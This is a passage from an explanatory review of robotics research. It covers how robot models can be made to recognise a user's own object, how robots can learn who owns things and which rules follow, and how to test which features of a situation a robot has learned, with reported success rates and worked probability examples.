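None of these methods would let the robot tell Ana's mug from similar ones, which it has to do before it can treat the mug differently. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (Lee, Mo and Han, 2026) starts from a robot model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. When someone asks for "my cup", such a model directs the robot to any cup, regardless of details such as a chip on the rim. Lee and colleagues change the model's inputs without changing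 the model itself.

1. The user supplies about five photographs of the cup.
2. A detector finds every cup in the camera image.
3. Another program compares each of these cups with the photographs. Each photograph votes for the cup it most resembles, and the cup with the most votes wins.
4. A third program outlines the winning cup, tints it red and follows it from frame to frame.
5. The system changes "bring my cup" to "bring the red cup" and passes the instruction and the tinted images to the robot model.

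The method was tested in simulation and on a real arm, with eight kinds of everyday object. In the tests below, the user's object stood next to two others of the same kind. The middle column shows the range of results for three other methods. Two of them described the object in words, and the third taught the model a new word for it.

| Task | Unmodified robot | Description or new word | Tinted object |
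|---|---|---|---|
| Point out the object (real arm) | 30.0% | 40.0–45.0% | 80.0% |
| Pick it up and put it somewhere (real arm) | 18.8% | 27.5–31.2% | 58.8% |
| Select a cup (simulation) | 40.4% | 50.0–54.8% | 60.8% |
| Select a leather bag (simulation) | 33.6% | 51.2–52.4% | 89.2% |

The unmodified robot did about as well as guessing when it had to point out one of three objects. The method needed both the tint and the new wording. In two sets of simulated tasks, tinting the object without changing the instruction gave success rates of 7.3% and 5.2%, compared with 62.7% and 83.5% for the full method. Using one photograph instead of five lowered the full method's rates to 45.6% and 61.9%. On the real arm, about half of the failures occurred because different cameras had picked out different objects. In the other half, the robot chose the right object but handled it badly.

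The method that taught the model a new word shows that recognising an object isn't enough for a robot to pick it up reliably. With the new word, a related model was more than 95% accurate at recognising whether a picture showed the user's object. But the robot model, using the same word, succeeded in picking up a particular pen holder only 24.0% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the tint. The robot's attention tended to shift to similar objects as it moved. Ana's robot could likewise have an accurate record of her mug and still reach for the wrong mug.

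### Knowing whose cup it is

Photographs tell the robot which mug "my cup" refers to, but not what it may do with the mug. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a system that learns who owns what and which rules follow from it. It stores three kinds of information:

- the probability that each person owns each object,
- general rules, such as "don't throw away anything that someone owns", and
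- permissions for single objects, which can override the rules. For instance, a robot might be allowed to handle everything Blake owns except his favourite pencil.

The system estimates who owns an object from its position, its colour and who last handled it. It can also infer ownership from a prohibition. Suppose it has a rule against throwing away objects that someone owns. It estimates a 30% chance that the blue mug is Ana's and, independently, a 20% chance that it is her housemate's. The chance that at least one of them owns it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. If someone forbids the robot to throw the mug away, and no other rule explains this, the probability that it is Ana's rises to 0.30/0.44, or 68%, and the probability that it is her housemate's rises to 45%. These add up to more than 100% because people can own things jointly.

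The robot learns rules from examples by looking for a condition that covers the forbidden objects but not the permitted ones. In simulations with 20 blocks and three owners, it predicted 94.5% of permissions correctly after seeing half of them, and 78.7% after seeing a quarter. Assuming that everything was allowed would have been right 58.3% of the time. When the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to, and people corrected it as it went, it made about 6 mistakes, compared with 15 without learning.

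Tan and colleagues also demonstrated the system on a real robot. When a user said "No Baxter, that's mine!", the robot stopped throwing away a red object and left the other red objects alone, because it correctly guessed that they were also his. It then refused another person's order to throw away an object it believed was the first user's, but obeyed when that person claimed to be the sole owner. Ana's housemate could get the robot to throw away Ana's mug by making the same claim.

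Together, the two systems would let a robot find Ana's mug among similar ones and leave it alone when clearing out the cupboard. Neither represents why the mug matters, so the robot would treat all her mugs the same unless she gave a separate instruction for this one. That instruction would protect the mug but would not show what else she might want to protect.

### Testing what the robot represents

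As with the grinder, ordinary mornings may not show whether the robot has the right features, so researchers need tests that change something. The simplest test changes one feature and keeps the others the same. To tell whether Ana's choice depends on the time or the temperature, the robot could turn the heating on early one January morning and offer her both hot and iced coffee at seven. She takes the iced coffee with probability 0.95 if she cares about the cold and 0.05 if she cares about the time. A single choice of iced coffee therefore favours the temperature explanation by about 20 to 1, whereas the thirty ordinary mornings favoured neither.

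The test is useful even if the robot has never considered temperature. At first, it would treat the iced coffee as a mistake by Ana. But if she chose iced coffee on three warm mornings in a row, the probability of this under the robot's model would be about 1 in 9,400. The robot should then suspect that its list is incomplete.

Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, ran a test close to this one. A push on a robot arm changes many features at once, so they had the robot repeat a movement exactly while someone rearranged the scene. In one experiment, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. When trained on pushes, all four learning programs wrongly learned to avoid the area where both objects had stood. When only the laptop was moved, one program learned to avoid the laptop, two learned to avoid too large an area,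 and the fourth, Bobu and colleagues' method, still failed. Ngui and colleagues produced the data themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary users would give clear answers.

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only in combination. If the robot compared hot and iced coffee only in a cold kitchen, it would conclude that Ana always prefers it hot, even if she prefers it iced in a warm kitchen. With five features that can each be present or absent, the robot needs five changes to an ordinary morning to test each feature separately, ten more to test every pair, and 32 mornings in total to test every combination. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' participants came close to testing combinations when they compared what the robot had learned at several levels of sharpness and heat.

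Offering Ana a duplicate of the blue mug, as described earlier, would show whether the robot needs a separate entry for it, but only if she knows which mug is which. If the robot swapped them secretly and she didn't notice, she would behave the same however attached she was to the old one. Lee and colleagues used lookalikes to test whether a robot could find the right object, not whether the owner would accept a lookalike instead. Tan and colleagues tested only rules about ownership.

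Researchers could run the duplicate test with mugs that people bring from home. They could include mugs that people use every day but don't care about, to check that a refusal reflects attachment and not just the trouble of swapping. A robot that had watched the same people at home would then predict who would refuse. If its predictions were no better than guesses based on how often each person used their mug, it would not have learned what made the mug matter.
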